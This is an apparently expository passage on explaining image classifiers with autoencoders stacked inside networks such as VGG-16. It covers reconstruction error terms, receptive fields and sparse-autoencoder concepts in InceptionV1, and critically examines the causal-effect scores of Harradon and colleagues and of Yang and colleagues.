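A third option is to keep the reconstruction error. For each image, the experimenter stores the difference between an autoencoder's input and its output, then adds this *error term* to the reconstruction before the signal continues. The sum equals the original activations, so on that image the deviation is zero at every site and no error builds up. The code still divides the activations into concepts, except for the error term, which belongs to none of them.

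The transcoders in the rounding test by Mazur and colleagues used such error terms. With the correction in a single denoising step, the average cosine similarity to the original latents was between 0.985 and 1.000, compared with 0.784 for uncorrected transcoders in all four steps. These figures aren't directly comparable because the number of steps differs. The correction also guarantees high similarity by taking the missing part from the original network, so the similarity doesn't show that the transcoders are accurate.

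The share of the computation that goes through the error terms is a more informative measure. Mazur and colleagues traced what makes individual image features active. On average, earlier features accounted for 46% of the input to such a feature, error terms for 30%, and the network's input for 12%. The rest was lost when they simplified the diagram. Some of the 30% is also due to simplification, since it includes features they didn't trace further. For features in the part of the network that processes text, earlier features accounted for 84%.

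Shi and colleagues report comparable figures for language models. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues traced the paths from a model's input to its output and weighted them by strength. With an ordinary transcoder in each layer, 37% of the weighted paths avoided every error term, meaning the part of the computation that the transcoders leave unexplained. With cross-layer transcoders of the same total size, the share rose to 61%. In separate experiments, Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so these terms carry information that the model depends on.

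In a stack, error terms would also break the chain of codes. Each error term contains exactly the information that the code lost and carries it past the code to the next site. Two images with identical codes could then get different answers. This is more faithful to the target network, which can distinguish the images, but a reader couldn't tell from the explanation what distinguishes them.

Adding the error term back causes another problem when an experimenter changes a concept. Suppose an activation is 2.0 in the target network and 1.7 in the reconstruction, so the error term is 0.3. Switching off the "head" concept lowers the reconstruction to 0.5, and adding the stored error gives 0.8. But if the error arose because the autoencoder underestimated the head's contribution, the missing 0.3 should have disappeared too. The activation then falls by 1.2 when it should have fallen by 1.5. The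 error term is exact only for the unchanged image, so the experimenter must either keep it and risk changing the concept incompletely, or leave it out and start from a network that has already drifted from its target.

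## How the choice of layers changes the concepts

Before training a stack, the experimenter must choose the depth of the shallowest insertion site, the spacing between sites, and the number of sites. These choices are partly independent, since a stack that runs from the first layer to the last could have three sites or thirteen. The stack doesn't explain anything before the shallowest site, so that site's depth limits how simple the concepts can be. The spacing determines how much of the network's computation happens between one set of concepts and the next. Each additional site gives the user more concepts to inspect and adds reconstruction error.

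Harradon and colleagues spaced their autoencoders evenly over the convolutional layers but don't name the layers. Their VGG-16 results have five levels, numbered 0 to 4. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers in blocks of two, two, three, three and three, with a pooling step after each block (*Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation*, 2024, architecture appendix). Taking every third layer, starting with the first, gives five evenly spaced sites, at layers 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. The last four are each at the end of a block and are usually called conv2_2, conv3_3, conv4_3 and conv5_3, where the first digit is the block and the second is the position within it. Harradon and colleagues may have used other layers, but these four make a convenient example.

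### The concepts in the 2018 paper

Harradon and colleagues illustrate four concepts with sample images:

| Autoencoder | Target network | Photographs | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | VGG-19 | Birds | Head |
| Second | VGG-19 | Birds | Body colour |
| Fourth | VGG-16 | Pedestrians | Feet |
| Fourth | VGG-16 | Pedestrians | Outline of a person |

We can't infer the effect of depth from these examples, because the two shallow concepts come from a bird classifier and the two deep ones from a pedestrian detector. The head concept also comes from a shallower autoencoder than the colour concept, which is surprising because a head is an arrangement of eye, beak and outline, while a small patch of the image is enough to recognise a colour.

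The concept may be simpler than its name. For example, a channel that responds to small dark spots would often be active at a bird's eye, and someone looking at the pictures might call it a head detector. Harradon and colleagues' method of choosing neighbouring photographs could encourage this mistake. They compare two feature images by adding up the absolute differences at each position, so two photographs count as similar only if the concept is active in the same place in both.

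The effect is strongest at shallow sites, where the grid is fine. Suppose a concept at conv2_2 has the value 1 in a patch of 4 by 4 positions and 0 elsewhere. Neighbouring positions there are 2 pixels apart, so if the same bird appears 8 pixels further right in another photograph, the patch moves four positions and no longer overlaps the original. The distance between the two feature images is 32. A photograph where the concept is inactive is only 16 away, so it counts as the closer match. At conv5_3, where positions are 16 pixels apart, the same shift is only half a position and would change the feature image much less.

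The nearest neighbours of a shallow concept are therefore likely to be photographs with the same layout. If they all have a bird's head in the same corner, a viewer will think the channel detects heads, even if it detects dark spots. Harradon and colleagues also took the neighbours of the head concept from an augmented dataset. Augmentation usually adds altered copies of existing photographs, so some neighbours may be versions of the same picture.

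### How much of the image a concept can cover

Whether a shallow concept could be a head detector at all depends partly on its receptive field. Let $r$ be the width of a layer's receptive field in pixels and $j$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions of its grid. In VGG-16, the 3 by 3 filters move one position at a time and the 2 by 2 pooling windows move two, as Simonyan and Zisserman specify. The rules are then

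$$\text{convolution: } r \to r+2j, \qquad \text{pooling: } r \to r+j,\quad j \to 2j.$$

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives derivations for convolutional networks in general, along with software that does the calculation.

A single pixel has $r=1$ and $j=1$. The first block widens the receptive field to 5 pixels, and pooling makes it 6 pixels with $j=2$. The two convolutions of the second block then add 4 pixels each, so conv2_2 has a receptive field of 14 by 14 pixels. The same calculation gives 40 pixels at conv3_3, 92 at conv4_3 and 196 at conv5_3. The region a site can respond to therefore widens very unevenly, even between sites the same number of layers apart. It widens by 26 pixels from conv2_2 to conv3_3 and by 104 from conv4_3 to conv5_3.

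The encoder's three convolutional layers widen the area that a concept covers. Harradon and colleagues don't give their filter size or stride, so this example assumes 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 1. At conv3_3, where $j=4$, each encoder layer adds 8 pixels, so the code's receptive field is 64 pixels wide instead of 40. If the stack also has an autoencoder at conv2_2, the signal first passes through that autoencoder's three encoder and three decoder layers. With $j=2$, these six layers add 4 pixels each, or 24 in total, so the code at conv3_3 can depend on an area 88 pixels wide. The table gives the widths for a stack with all four sites.

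| Site | Layer alone | With its own encoder | With its own encoder and all earlier autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2_2 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 64 | 88 |
| conv4_3 | 92 | 140 | 212 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 292 | 460 |

The image is only 224 pixels wide, so a concept at conv4_3 could depend on almost all of it, although a conv4_3 channel in the target network could not. Inserting an autoencoder after the pooling step that follows conv3_3, rather than directly after conv3_3, would double $j$ before the encoder starts, and the encoder would then widen the receptive field to 92 pixels instead of 64.

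These widths are upper limits, and pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2016) shows that influence has a Gaussian distribution over the receptive field, and that the effective area is only a fraction of the theoretical one. We can see why by counting paths along one row. Three layers with filters three positions wide connect an output to seven input positions, by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. If all the weights are equal, each outermost position has a seventh of the influence of the central one. Six such layers connect an output to thirteen positions, but the middle five account for 79% of the paths. An autoencoder that reconstructs its input well should spread the signal even less, since each reconstructed activation mostly follows the original at the same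 position.

Nothing forces the encoder to stay local. It is a small convolutional network, so it can combine activations that the target network has not yet combined at that depth. For example, the target network might detect eyes and beaks at an early site but combine them only several layers later. An encoder at the early site could learn to respond to an eye beside a beak, and the user would see a "head" concept at a depth where the target network has none. This is another possible explanation for the bird heads in the shallowest code. In that case, the autoencoded network would depend on the concept, but the concept's depth would mislead the user about where the target network forms it.

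Using 1 by 1 filters in the encoder and decoder could avoid this. Each code value would then depend on the activations at a single position, and the receptive field would stay at 14, 40, 92 and 196 pixels. The autoencoder could no longer smooth out irregularities or merge neighbouring parts, so the feature images might look less tidy. Harradon and colleagues did not try this, but most later work with sparse autoencoders on convolutional networks encodes one position at a time.

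### Separate autoencoders at different depths of InceptionV1

The most detailed evidence on how learned concepts change with depth comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Its first three convolutional layers are ordinary. Each later layer has parallel branches with different filter sizes, and the network joins their outputs.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of the first five layers. The autoencoders learned from clean activations, sampled at ten positions in each training image. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

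One feature in the second layer responds to a gradual change in brightness. Earlier work could not classify the neuron that contributes most to this feature. The autoencoder splits that neuron into features for brightness gradients in different directions, colour contrast and fine striped patterns. In the fifth layer, a neuron that responds to boundaries with fur on one side splits into a feature for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. The fifth layer also has neurons that detect curves in particular orientations, with gaps where no neuron responds. Gorton found new features that fill several of these gaps.

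The progression from brightness and colour to boundaries and curves is plausible, but Gorton presents a few examples and says that they are not a systematic study. The relative size of the code also changed with depth. It was twice as wide as the layer's input in the first layer, four times as wide in the next two, and eight times as wide in the last two. We therefore can't compare the number of concepts at different depths, since part of any difference would come from the size of the code.

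The sparsity penalty also had an effect. One neuron in the fifth layer responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it with one feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. An experimenter who used different penalties at two layers could easily mistake the resulting difference for an effect of depth.

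In a branched layer, one must also choose which branches to train on. Gorton at first trained autoencoders on only one branch in each of the two branched layers, assuming that a feature would belong to the branch with the most suitable filter size. Later autoencoders trained on the whole fifth layer showed that this was largely wrong. Some features had up to 80% of their weight in the branch with 5 by 5 filters and others had almost none there, but many seemed to be spread over several branches. In a stack, an autoencoder on a single branch would miss parts of these features, and the other branches would carry information around it, as a skip connection does.

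Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued with the next five layers, called mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders cover whole layers and allow exactly 32 active features per position. Bozoukov then looked at the features whose weight lies largely in the 5 by 5 branch:

| Layer | Typical features in the 5 by 5 branch |
|---|---|
| mixed4a | Complex geometric shapes |
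| mixed4b | Animals in particular poses or facing a particular way |
| mixed4c | Some poses, some general animal features |
| mixed4d and mixed4e | Particular species |

Other branches contain different features, such as colours in the 1 by 1 branch of mixed4d. Colour features therefore also appear in later layers, which makes the second-level "body colour" concept in the 2018 paper less odd. Bozoukov also traced a connection through three layers, from features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b, to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, to features for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

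Here too the evidence consists of selected examples. A feature counts as specialised if about 40% of its weight lies in the 5 by 5 branch, so more than half of it may be elsewhere. Bozoukov also found very similar features in the neighbouring layers mixed4b and mixed4c, and suggests that the network partly copies them from one to the next. This matters for the spacing of a stack, because autoencoders at both layers would probably produce many duplicate concepts.

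Even within a single layer, the number of concepts depends on what the method treats as one concept. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) returned to the curve detectors of InceptionV1 with an autoencoder whose code is divided into blocks of several values. The sparsity rule switches whole blocks on or off. One block was active for curves in every orientation, and its values showed the orientation. In their view, the many separate curve features are pieces of one continuous structure, which the sparse autoencoder divides, not the network.

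To see what the block represents, Fel and colleagues generated artificial curves at all orientations $\theta$ and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ to the activations. Since $\theta$ returns to its starting point after a full turn, $m$ can be written as a sum of waves:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(u_\omega\cos\omega\theta+v_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big),$$

where $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are fixed directions in the space of activations. The waves with $\omega=1$, 2 and 3 account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together. The wave with $\omega=1$ distinguishes all orientations. The wave with $\omega=2$ has the same value after half a turn, so it can't distinguish a curve from one that bends the opposite way. This would explain why some neurons in the network respond equally to both.

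A feature image in the 2018 method has only one value per position, so it can't represent both the strength of a curve and its orientation. Representing both would take several channels, which the user would see as separate concepts. Fel and colleagues expect deeper layers to represent more complex contours in a similar way, but their results on InceptionV1 cover only curves. In DINOv3, a newer vision model, they found that the average block used about three dimensions, even when it had room for sixteen. They measured this only in the final layer, so we don't know whether concepts have more dimensions in deeper layers.

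### Connecting the concepts of different layers

The studies of InceptionV1 mostly describe each layer separately. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, measure how concepts in different layers are connected, without inserting anything into the network. For one class at a time, they divide photographs of the class into regions by clustering each chosen layer's activations, then group similar regions from all the photographs, treating each group as a concept.

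To measure the connection between two concepts, they train a linear classifier on the earlier layer's activations to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the earlier concept. For each region of the later concept, they then check whether a small step in this direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the connection is the share of regions for which it would, so 45 of 50 regions gives a strength of 0.9.

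The regions grew with the receptive field, as intended, while an older method that divides images by colour gave regions of about the same size at every layer. In graphs of all the layers of three networks, including VGG-16, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 per class, at 30 to 40% of the network's depth, and fell to about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. The 2018 list for VGG-16 has three, three, two, two and four concepts from the shallowest level to the deepest, so it doesn't show this decline. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the number of concepts that survive depends on the autoencoder's sparsity penalty and the number of channels in its code.

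One example follows the class "tow truck" through all thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16. Layer 8 has concepts for wheels and for areas of asphalt, which combine in layer 9 into a wheel on the road. Autoencoders only at layers 7 and 10 would miss this step. The user might see a wheel at layer 7 and a wheel on the road at layer 10, but not when the asphalt became important.

Kowal and colleagues also analysed graphs with only four layers, chosen at roughly even distances. They consider the results broadly consistent with those from the graphs of every layer, but some details depend on the spacing. Later concepts have stronger connections than earlier ones in the four-layer graphs, whereas the average strength in VGG-16 falls towards the end when every layer is included. They conclude that connections between adjacent layers differ greatly from connections across several layers. A strong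 arrow between distant sites in a stack may therefore not mean that the connections at each step in between are strong.

A graph of only a few layers can show roughly where a mistake begins. A ResNet-50 classified a picture of a tricycle as a rickshaw. In a four-layer graph, the wheels and handlebars matched concepts for tricycles, but the collapsible hood matched concepts for rickshaws from the second layer onwards. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the hood may have caused the error. Examining a single layer near the output could have shown that the hood mattered, but not how early it began to match rickshaw concepts. Including more layers gives more detail but takes longer. On one graphics processor, a four-layer graph took about 15 minutes and a graph of all layers took 36 hours.

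The connections describe the unmodified network, which is an advantage over a stack. But the groups of regions may leave out information that the next layer uses, so a later concept may depend on information that belongs to no earlier concept. In a stack, all the information in a later concept must have passed through the earlier code.

### When the same concept differs between layers

A user who finds "stripes" at two sites will probably assume that both concepts mean the same thing. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested a similar assumption for concept directions, which they obtained with linear classifiers much as Kowal and colleagues did. Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the directions for the same concept in the earlier and the later layer. The directions are consistent if adding $v_1$ to the earlier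 activations always has the same effect as adding $v_2$ to the later ones:

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2 \quad\text{for every input.}$$

An ordinary ReLU can make this impossible. Suppose the earlier layer has one activation $a$, and the next layer computes $a-1$ and replaces negative results with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 0 leaves the output at 0, but adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. No single value of $v_2$ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that for a differentiable $f$, consistent directions exist only if

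$$f(a)=g(a)+Ma+b,$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant and $g$ repeats itself whenever $a$ changes by $v_1$. Adding $v_1$ then leaves $g$ unchanged and adds $Mv_1$ to the output, so $v_2=Mv_1$. A trained network is unlikely to repeat itself in exactly the direction of a concept.

Nicolson and colleagues confirmed that directions for the concept "striped" in neighbouring layers near the end of a ResNet-50 did not have the same effect. Even when they optimised a direction in the later layer to match the earlier one, some error remained. The mismatch was smaller than for random directions, so the layers share something. They suspect that each layer represents a different component of the concept.

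These differences can change the explanation. A common test, TCAV, counts how often a small step in the direction of a concept raises the score for a class. For tigers and leopards, stripes had a positive influence in the penultimate layer, but the test found no sensitivity to them in earlier layers. The classifiers recognised stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested, so the concept was present throughout. In a network trained on artificial images, a cross counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next.

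To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score:

$$S=|2(s-0.5)|,$$

where $s$ is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is higher than for random directions. If all layers agree, $S$ is 1. If three layers out of four agree, it is 0.5, and if the layers are evenly divided, it is 0. The average was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for ImageNet. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, but 23% and 14% had a score of 0.5 or less. Someone who tests only one layer could therefore get the wrong impression fairly often, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several. *GCAV* (2025) instead proposes global concept vectors to make the results consistent across layers.

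Each autoencoder in a stack learns its own code, and the target network's layers connect these codes, so directions don't need to be consistent from one layer to the next. This also means that two concepts with the same name at different layers need separate interpretations. Before treating them as one concept at two levels, the user should check which images activate each one and whether the same images activate both.

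Another approach uses one code for all layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from every layer of a language model, treating each layer's activations as separate training examples. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, because the residual stream carries information forward.

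Over many tokens, a feature was often active at several layers, but for any one token it was usually active at only one. For example, if a feature is active only at layer 2 for half of the tokens and only at layer 4 for the other half, the variance of its layer number is 1 over all tokens but 0 for each single token. In the Pythia language models, the variance of a typical feature's layer number over all tokens was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together. For a single token, it was only about 1 to 10% of the feature's variance over all tokens.

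If image classifiers behave similarly, the depth at which a concept appears may depend on the photograph. A large, clear wheel might activate a wheel concept at one site, while a small or partly hidden one might activate a similar concept only at the next. We can't test this by applying Lawson and colleagues' method directly to VGG-16, because the method needs the same number of channels in every layer. Even in language models, the layers don't represent information in exactly the same way. When Lawson and colleagues first transformed each layer's activations to make them more alike, features became less spread out across layers overall, contrary to their expectation.

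### Choosing the sites of a stack

Placing the shallowest autoencoder early lets the explanation include simple features such as colours and edges, but every later layer then works from altered activations. Placing it later preserves more of the original computation and gives the user less to inspect, but a large part of the network becomes a single unexplained step. Autoencoders close to the output tend to produce concepts almost as general as the class itself. In the 2018 list for VGG-16, the concept with the largest estimated effect comes from the deepest level.

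With more sites between the shallowest and the deepest, the user can follow smaller steps, such as wheels and asphalt combining into a wheel on the road. But each additional autoencoder adds error, and neighbouring codes may contain nearly the same concepts. The receptive fields also grow. With 3 by 3 filters and an autoencoder at each of the six layers before conv3_3, a code at conv3_3 could depend on an area 232 pixels wide, wider than the entire image. With only one earlier autoencoder, at conv2_2, the width was 88 pixels. Adding autoencoders could therefore make it harder to tell at what depth the target network combines distant parts of the image, unless the autoencoders use 1 by 1 filters.

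Spacing the sites evenly by number of layers is simple but somewhat arbitrary. An experimenter could instead place them where the concepts change most, for example by first training separate autoencoders that need little compute on clean activations and comparing their features. The end of each block is another reasonable place for a site in VGG-16, since the receptive field grows faster after each pooling step.

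Harradon and colleagues trained a sequential stack of autoencoders for each of three networks, but they report no comparison of different depths, spacings or numbers of sites within the same network. The evidence that concepts change with depth comes from separate sparse autoencoders, clusters and linear classifiers, all applied to activations from networks with no autoencoders inserted. The evidence on spacing comes from the concept graphs of Kowal and colleagues, who also inserted no autoencoders. It is better documented that error grows as more layers are replaced, but only in transformers whose replacement parts were not trained on each other's outputs.

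A direct test would be to train stacks with two, four and eight sites on the same classifier, keeping the deepest site fixed, and compare their deepest codes on the same photographs. Each stack would need several training runs with different random seeds, because autoencoders trained mainly on the output can learn different concepts each time. If the codes differed more between stacks than between seeds, the concepts at the deepest site would depend on the earlier sites as well as on the target network.

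## Testing the concepts by switching them off

A finished stack produces a set of feature images for every photograph, but the images alone don't show which concepts affect the answer, and correlation is a poor guide. Suppose a detector gives an average pedestrian probability of 0.9 when a "feet" concept is active and 0.4 when it isn't. The feet concept may not cause this difference, because photographs with feet usually contain a whole person. An experimenter can test this by switching the concept off in the photographs where it was active. If the average falls only to 0.89, feet had almost no effect of their own.

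Harradon and colleagues run this kind of experiment on all the concepts at once and summarise the results in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it.

### From feature images to a probability model

The experiment has six steps:

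1. Run a photograph through the autoencoded network. At each site, set each feature image to zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others.
2. Let the later layers and autoencoders work from the altered codes, and record the later codes and the output.
3. Repeat this for a set of training photographs, keeping a record of which feature images were set to zero.
4. Discard the channels whose values hardly vary.
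5. Average each remaining feature image over all its positions, so that every concept has one number per photograph.
6. Sort these numbers into two bins, low and high, and fit the Bayesian network to the resulting data.

Each concept's parents are all the concepts at the previous level, because inserting the autoencoders creates a causal chain in which each code is computed from the one before it. The parents of the shallowest concepts are the photograph's class label and any other labels it has.

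For $n$ variables, the model gives the joint probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid pa_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $x_i$. An *intervention*, written $do(x_i)$, fixes one variable from outside. It removes the factor for that variable and leaves the others unchanged. Switching off "feet" therefore changes later concepts but not earlier ones, whereas merely observing that no feet are visible would also make an earlier "vertical edges" concept less likely.

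Harradon and colleagues tested three combinations of network and dataset: VGG-19 on Birds200, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of birds; VGG-16 on the Inria pedestrian photographs; and JN6, a small six-layer convolutional network, also on the Inria photographs. The list of effects for VGG-16 has fourteen concepts. With each concept switched off at a probability of 0.1, an average of 1.4 are off per photograph, and 23% of photographs keep all fourteen. In 10,000 photographs, each concept would be off about 1,000 times and each pair about 100 times, so a single dataset can be used for all the concepts.

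The model is small, with three, three, two, two and four concepts at its five levels. If the class label has two values and the output depends only on the deepest level, all the tables together contain 86 rows. The tables are this small only because few concepts are active and each has just two values. With twenty concepts per level, the table for a single concept would have $2^{20}$ rows, more than a million, and most combinations would never occur in the data.

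Harradon and colleagues found that two bins were enough to maximise the probability of the data under the model. That criterion favours few bins unless one corrects for their number. A value spread evenly over its range falls into a given bin with probability 1/2 if there are two bins and 1/4 if there are four, so the same data look less probable with finer bins even if the model is no worse. They don't mention a correction, so the result is weak evidence that only the difference between low and high matters.

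### The expected causal effect

To rank the concepts, Harradon and colleagues define the effect of setting concept $X_i$ to the value $x_i$ on an outcome $x_j$ as

$$\text{Effect}(x_i\to x_j,Z)=P(x_j\mid do(x_i),Z_{X_i})-P(x_j\mid Z_{X_i}).$$

Here $Z$ is the evidence, meaning whatever the user has observed, and $Z_{X_i}$ is the part of it that does not lie downstream of $X_i$. The comparison is with no intervention at all, whereas the usual definition of a causal effect compares two interventions, such as on and off. The *expected causal effect* is the average over the possible values of the concept, weighted by how probable each value is given all the evidence:

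$$E_{X_i}[\text{Effect}]=\sum_{x_i}P(X_i=x_i\mid Z)\,\text{Effect}(x_i\to x_j,Z).$$

Take one concept $x$ that is high in half of all photographs, and an output $y$ that is 1 for "pedestrian". Suppose the probability of $y=1$ is 0.9 if $x$ is high and 0.3 if $x$ is low, and that nothing else influences both. Without an intervention, the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Setting $x$ to high raises it by 0.3, and setting $x$ to low reduces it by 0.3. If we have no evidence, both values have a weight of 0.5 and the score is

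$$0.5\times0.3+0.5\times(-0.3)=0,$$

although the concept clearly matters. Now suppose we observe that the output is "pedestrian". The probability that $x$ is high rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75, and the score becomes

$$0.75\times0.3+0.25\times(-0.3)=0.15.$$

The difference is zero for any numbers when there is no evidence and $x$ and $y$ have no common cause, because the weighted average of $P(y\mid do(x))$ is then $P(y)$. Ranking by this score is possible only because the evidence makes some values of the concept more probable than others.

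Substituting the weights into the formula gives a simple expression for the score when the outcome is the only evidence and there is no common cause:

$$E=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(P(y\mid x)\big)}{P(y)},$$

where the variance is taken over the values of $x$ before we observe the output. Some examples show how it behaves:

| How often $x$ is high | Probability of "pedestrian" if $x$ is high | If $x$ is low | Score after observing "pedestrian" |
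|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

Switching the concept from low to high changes the probability by 0.6 in every row, but the score depends heavily on how common the concept is. A variance also can't be negative, so a concept that makes "pedestrian" less likely, as in the last row, gets the same positive score as one that makes it more likely. A user who sees only the ranked list can't tell them apart.

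The evidence can also include the concepts. Suppose $x$ is high in one photograph, and the concepts at the previous level had already made this 95% probable. The probability of "pedestrian" without an intervention is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87, and setting $x$ to the value it already has raises this by only 0.03. If the earlier concepts had made a high $x$ only 50% probable, the same concept would score 0.3. So a concept that is predictable from earlier ones gets a low score, even if the network relies on it completely. Harradon and colleagues don't specify which variables they treat as evidence, so the scores are hard to interpret precisely.

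Their explanation of the weighting also doesn't quite match the formula. They write that once the output is known to be true, every concept's effect on a false output is zero. But in the example, the formula gives a score of −0.15 for "no pedestrian" after the output "pedestrian". To get zero, a program would need an extra rule that excludes outcomes the evidence has ruled out.

### The effects for the pedestrian detector

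Harradon and colleagues publish a full list of effects only for VGG-16 on the Inria photographs. The scores, averaged over the dataset, are:

| Level | Scores of its concepts |
|---|---|
| 0 (shallowest) | 0.017, 0.012, 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.028, 0.024, 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.057, 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.097 (outline of a person), 0.0007 (feet) |
| 4 (deepest) | 0.175, 0.008, 0.008, 0.003 |

The highest score rises by a factor of 1.7 to 2 from each level to the next, but the deeper concepts don't all score higher. Three of the four at the deepest level score less than the best concept at the shallowest, and the lowest score is at level 3. The scores are averages, and a concept's effect varies between photographs. In one photograph that Harradon and colleagues show, the outline concept has an effect of 0.13, the largest for that photograph, compared with its average of 0.097.

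The detector depends on edges and other simple features despite their low scores, because the deepest concepts are computed from these shallow ones. The scores are probably low because an effect has to pass through every level in between. If a shallow concept changes the probability of a later concept by 0.6, and the later concept changes the probability of "pedestrian" by 0.6, the shallow concept changes the output by only 0.36 along that path. Several paths can add up, but each additional level tends to weaken the effect of any single concept, so comparisons within a level are safer than comparisons between levels.

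The low score for feet also has several possible explanations. The detector may make little use of them. It may instead accept either an outline or a pair of feet as sufficient evidence, in which case switching off feet alone would matter only in photographs where the outline is hidden. Switching off both concepts together would test for this, and about one photograph in a hundred in the existing dataset should have exactly that combination switched off, but Harradon and colleagues report no result for pairs. The score would also be low if feet were visible in nearly all the pedestrian photographs or in very few.

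The paper also gives no margins of error for the scores. The large difference between 0.097 and 0.0007 is probably real, but the order of concepts scoring 0.0077 and 0.0076 could easily change with different photographs or another training run.

### A later study with the same losses

The only other measurements in this style come from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *When Causal Intervention Meets Image Masking and Adversarial Perturbation*, which also appeared as *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*. They reuse the three-part loss and the expected causal effect on four networks: VGG-19 for the birds; CheXNet, a 121-layer network that checks chest X-rays for up to fourteen diseases; VGG-16 for the thousand classes of ImageNet; and a network with two convolutional layers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

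Yang and colleagues present the bird experiment as a validation. They say earlier work had found a significant effect for feature 2 at layer 18 of VGG-19. They intervene at the same position, obtain an effect of 0.0076, and conclude that this suffices to validate the method. However, the 2018 paper gives no effect for any concept in the bird network, so there is no original figure to compare with 0.0076. It doesn't mention a layer 18 either. It does show a "feature 2" of the second autoencoder, which Harradon and colleagues interpret as body colour, and Yang and colleagues may have meant this concept. But an autoencoder's channels have no fixed order, so channel 2 of a new one trained from random weights may respond to something entirely different. A real replication would have to match the concepts by the photographs that activate them.

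For the other three networks, Yang and colleagues also measured the effects after covering a random 10% of each image. The table gives the scores in thousandths.

| Network | Level and channel | Concept switched off | With random masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 3, 4 | 4.51 | 0.0007 |
| CheXNet | 6, 5 | 2.84 | 0.012 |
| CheXNet | 6, 10 | 3.19 | 0.009 |
| CheXNet | 8, 5 | 3.19 | 0.012 |
| CheXNet | 10, 7 | 13.78 | −0.012 |
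| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3, 2 | 0.42 | 0.061 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 9, 10 | 8.93 | 0.072 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 13, 6 | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Fashion-MNIST network | 2, 3 | 0.50 | −0.019 |
| Fashion-MNIST network | 2, 7 | 0.25 | −0.041 |

Unlike the best effects in 2018, these don't grow steadily with depth. In the ImageNet network, the largest is at level 9, and the effect at level 13 is less than a tenth of it. In CheXNet, the deepest concept has the largest effect, but the one at level 3 has a larger effect than any at levels 6 and 8. Yang and colleagues give figures for only one or two concepts per level and don't explain how they selected them, so little can be concluded about depth in general. Two CheXNet concepts at different levels have the same score to five digits, 0.0031939, which could be a coincidence but looks more like a copying error.

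The fall under masking is implausibly steep, because a random mask over a tenth of an X-ray leaves most of the lung visible and should not reduce the network's dependence on a concept by a factor of several hundred. Yang and colleagues describe applying the mask to images whose concept they had already set to zero, so the column may show the additional effect of the mask. The small numbers would then mean only that random masks hardly change the average output. Yang and colleagues interpret them as a decline in the concept's causal importance.

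They also tried four kinds of adversarial attack, which alter an image's pixels slightly to mislead the classifier. For the deepest CheXNet concept, the scores were between −0.006 and 0.078 thousandths, compared with 13.78 without an attack. Yang and colleagues suggest using such drops to detect attacks. But the harmless random mask also gave a score close to zero for the same concept (−0.012), so a low score could result from either an attack or a mask.

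In a test more directly relevant to explanation, they covered the known symptoms in the X-rays and measured an effect of −0.16 thousandths, which at least has the expected sign. They also switched off units linked to another lung condition that a lung specialist had suggested, and found no obvious effect.

### Codes that no photograph would produce

Setting one neuron to an arbitrary value may produce a combination of activations that no image could cause, and the network's response could then be misleading. Harradon and colleagues give this as a reason for intervening on codes instead. In their view, the encoder captures the correlations between activations, so the activations decoded from an altered code should keep their normal statistics.

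This is only partly convincing. The decoder's training includes only codes that come from photographs, never codes with one channel removed. If "head" and "outline" are always active together, an outline without a head is as far outside the decoder's training data as a strange combination of activations is outside the network's. Harradon and colleagues evidently saw some risk, because they only set whole feature images to zero. Their autoencoders have only a few convolutional layers and keep the image's spatial layout, so arbitrary changes to the code could still produce impossible patterns.

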